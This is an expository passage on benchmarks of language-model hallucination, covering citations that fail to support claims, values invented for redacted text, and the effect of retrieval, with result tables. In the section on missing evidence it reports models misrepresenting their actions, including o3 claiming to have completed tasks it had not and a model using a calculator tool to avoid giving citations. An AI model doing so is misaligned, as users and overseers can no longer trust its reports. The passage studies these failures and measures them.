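A model can cite a work that does not exist, or cite a real one for something it does not contain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) calls these reference failures and content-grounding failures. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper required questions whose answers should not change over time. The citation leads to a real paper on the right subject, so a reader has to read the paper to discover the error.

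The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The instructions require the model being tested to cite a source for its factual claims.

An automated judge samples five claims from each answer and runs its own searches. It can open full web pages and PDFs, whereas an earlier method relied on search-engine snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for nonexistent packages, functions and arguments, and a single one fails the whole response. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search.

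| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average for both models, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions with it, and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

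On research questions, search cut reference failures from 28.1 to 6.4 percent of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude. It did much less to reduce content-grounding failures. With search, the cited source still failed to support 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5 percent of Claude's. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic pages, so Claude's lower rate may come partly from citing sources it could open rather than from reading sources more carefully.

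Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns on tasks that required citations but fell on programming tasks, apparently because the programming follow-ups narrowed to a specific function or bug.

These rates do not mean that a third of what a searching model writes is false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination here if its citation does not support it. The researchers also chose subjects where the relevant facts are obscure. The judge agreed with human labels on 87.9 percent of content decisions, while two people agreed with each other on 92.5 percent, and this check covered only about 120 claims from ten responses. Both models have since had several successors. However, the gap between how often the models find a real source and how often they represent it correctly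 is too large for judging errors to explain.

### Finding evidence and keeping to it

A model may be good at finding evidence but bad at keeping to it, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of Google benchmarks, therefore scores models on four separate tests: answering questions with a search tool, writing long answers based on a supplied document, answering questions from memory, and answering questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four. The scores below show accuracy in percent for five of the 15 models compared in December 2025.

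| Model | Search | Supplied document | Memory | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

OpenAI's o3 came within three points of GPT-5 on search but scored about half as high as GPT-5 on supplied documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on search but 5 points lower on documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored poorly on memory but well on search, which suggests that a model can be good at looking up facts without having memorized many. However, the tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from another does not measure how much searching helps.

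The low image scores and some RAG failures have a similar explanation: the supplied evidence covers only part of the question. One photograph shows a Mexican locomotive with the number 2203 on its front, and the user asks what it is and when it was introduced. The year isn't in the picture, so the model has to recall it from memory. In the example answer, it identifies the train but dates it to 1945 instead of 1949.

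Other tests focus on supplied documents alone. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes one from the company Vectara, which has tracked models' hallucination rates since 2023. A newer version gives the judging model examples in which people have marked the hallucinations, to overcome the limits of existing automatic detectors.

### Claims about evidence the model never had

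Sometimes the evidence is missing because someone has blacked out a figure, an image failed to upload or a program did not run. A model may still answer as though it had the evidence.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested this with 750 made-up documents about finance, law, medicine, news and technology. They replaced one value in each document with the word "redacted" and, in August 2026, asked 14 models for that value, with tools and thinking turned off. When they restored missing values as a control, the models answered almost perfectly, so an invented value didn't mean that a model couldn't read the document.

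On these questions, their scoring formula reduces to

score = 0.75r + 0.25c,

where r is the share of responses that declined or hedged, and c is 1 minus the model's average stated confidence in the values it made up. The lowest score was 0.379. Since c cannot be less than 0, r was at most 0.379/0.75, or about 0.51, so this model stated a made-up value without qualification at least 49 percent of the time. The highest score, 0.764, belonged to Amazon's Nova Pro. The same reasoning implies that it did so at most 31 percent of the time.

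Nova Pro ranked tenth on questions about people, places and works that do not exist. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on those questions but eleventh on the redacted documents. The ability to notice missing information in a document may therefore be partly separate from the ability to notice a gap in memory, though 14 models are too few to establish this.

Several more recent models did well on *HALC-Bench*, a related test in which the industry analyst Dilmegani asked 204 questions about a metric that a very long document did not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 100 percent, but it ran as an agent, so its result is not directly comparable.

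The same problem occurs with images and tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares o3 with GPT-5 on tasks where something necessary was missing or broken. The figures are the shares of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive because they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| What was wrong | o3 | GPT-5 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed from questions about charts | 87% | 9% |
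| Web browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task blocked by an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on these kinds of tasks, removing content or disabling tools and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not finish. The improvement shows that such training works on similar tasks, but not how far it generalizes. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline, the share correctly declined rose only from 44 to 53 percent.

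OpenAI also reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it had not. Suppose a coding agent writes that all the tests passed. Only the output of the test program could support that claim. If the agent never ran the program, the claim is unsupported, even if the tests would have passed. A summary of a file that the agent never opened is also unsupported, even if the agent guessed the contents correctly from the file's name. These claims are easier to catch than an invented birthday, because software can compare them with a log of the agent's actions.

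A tool can run without providing relevant evidence, so a reviewer who sees a tool call in the log also has to check what the tool returned and whether the answer follows from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists using a calculator tool to avoid citations among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks. OpenAI had earlier found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

### Retrieval as the main remedy

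The case for retrieval as the main remedy is strongest for short factual questions. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 with thinking answered 55 percent of SimpleQA correctly without web access. With search it reached 95.1 percent. Fan and colleagues cite this result as a sign that the test has become too easy, since about 3 percent of its reference answers are probably wrong. If a model has not stored a person's birthday, it needs an outside record, which retrieval can supply. Retrieval can also help when a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, because the model can read the fact on a page.

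Web access alone does not determine how often a model makes errors, because models with the same access can have very different error rates. OpenAI compared GPT-5 and o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing available to both, and found that GPT-5's rate of incorrect claims was 65 percent lower.

More recent rates are lower, though their exact size is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2 percent and, within hours, as 2 percent. OpenAI also changed the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. It said the corrected numbers were its best estimates. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol by the first figures and about a fifth as often by the second.

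Retrieval also does little to reduce errors that occur when the facts are already in the context. For example, a web page about receipts would not obviously have helped with Hu and colleagues' payroll question. Retrieved text supplies premises, but the model still has to draw the conclusion, unless the problem is precise enough for a proof checker.

A model that decides when to search must also recognise when it needs to. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about made-up paintings and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. As with half-familiar names, a trace in the training data may be enough to make a model guess. A search would help most with these obscure items. A system could search before every answer, but this takes time and fills the context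 with text that may be irrelevant.

Citations make errors easier to find if someone checks them. When Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check the claims in ten research answers, the work took about ten hours because they first had to understand the papers. Few users will take that long. A developer could instead run an automated judge on each draft and remove the claims that the cited passages do not support. The judge would miss some errors, but it would address the content-grounding failures that remain after search has found a real source.

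Checks of this kind don't help when the source is wrong. Ten web pages might all give Varrow's birthday as 9 May because they copied a misprint on the staff page, and a system that counted them as ten separate confirmations would be more confident in the wrong date. Models' own errors can also enter the evidence. A system that searches research papers may retrieve invented references of the kind Yin counted and treat them as evidence that the works exist.
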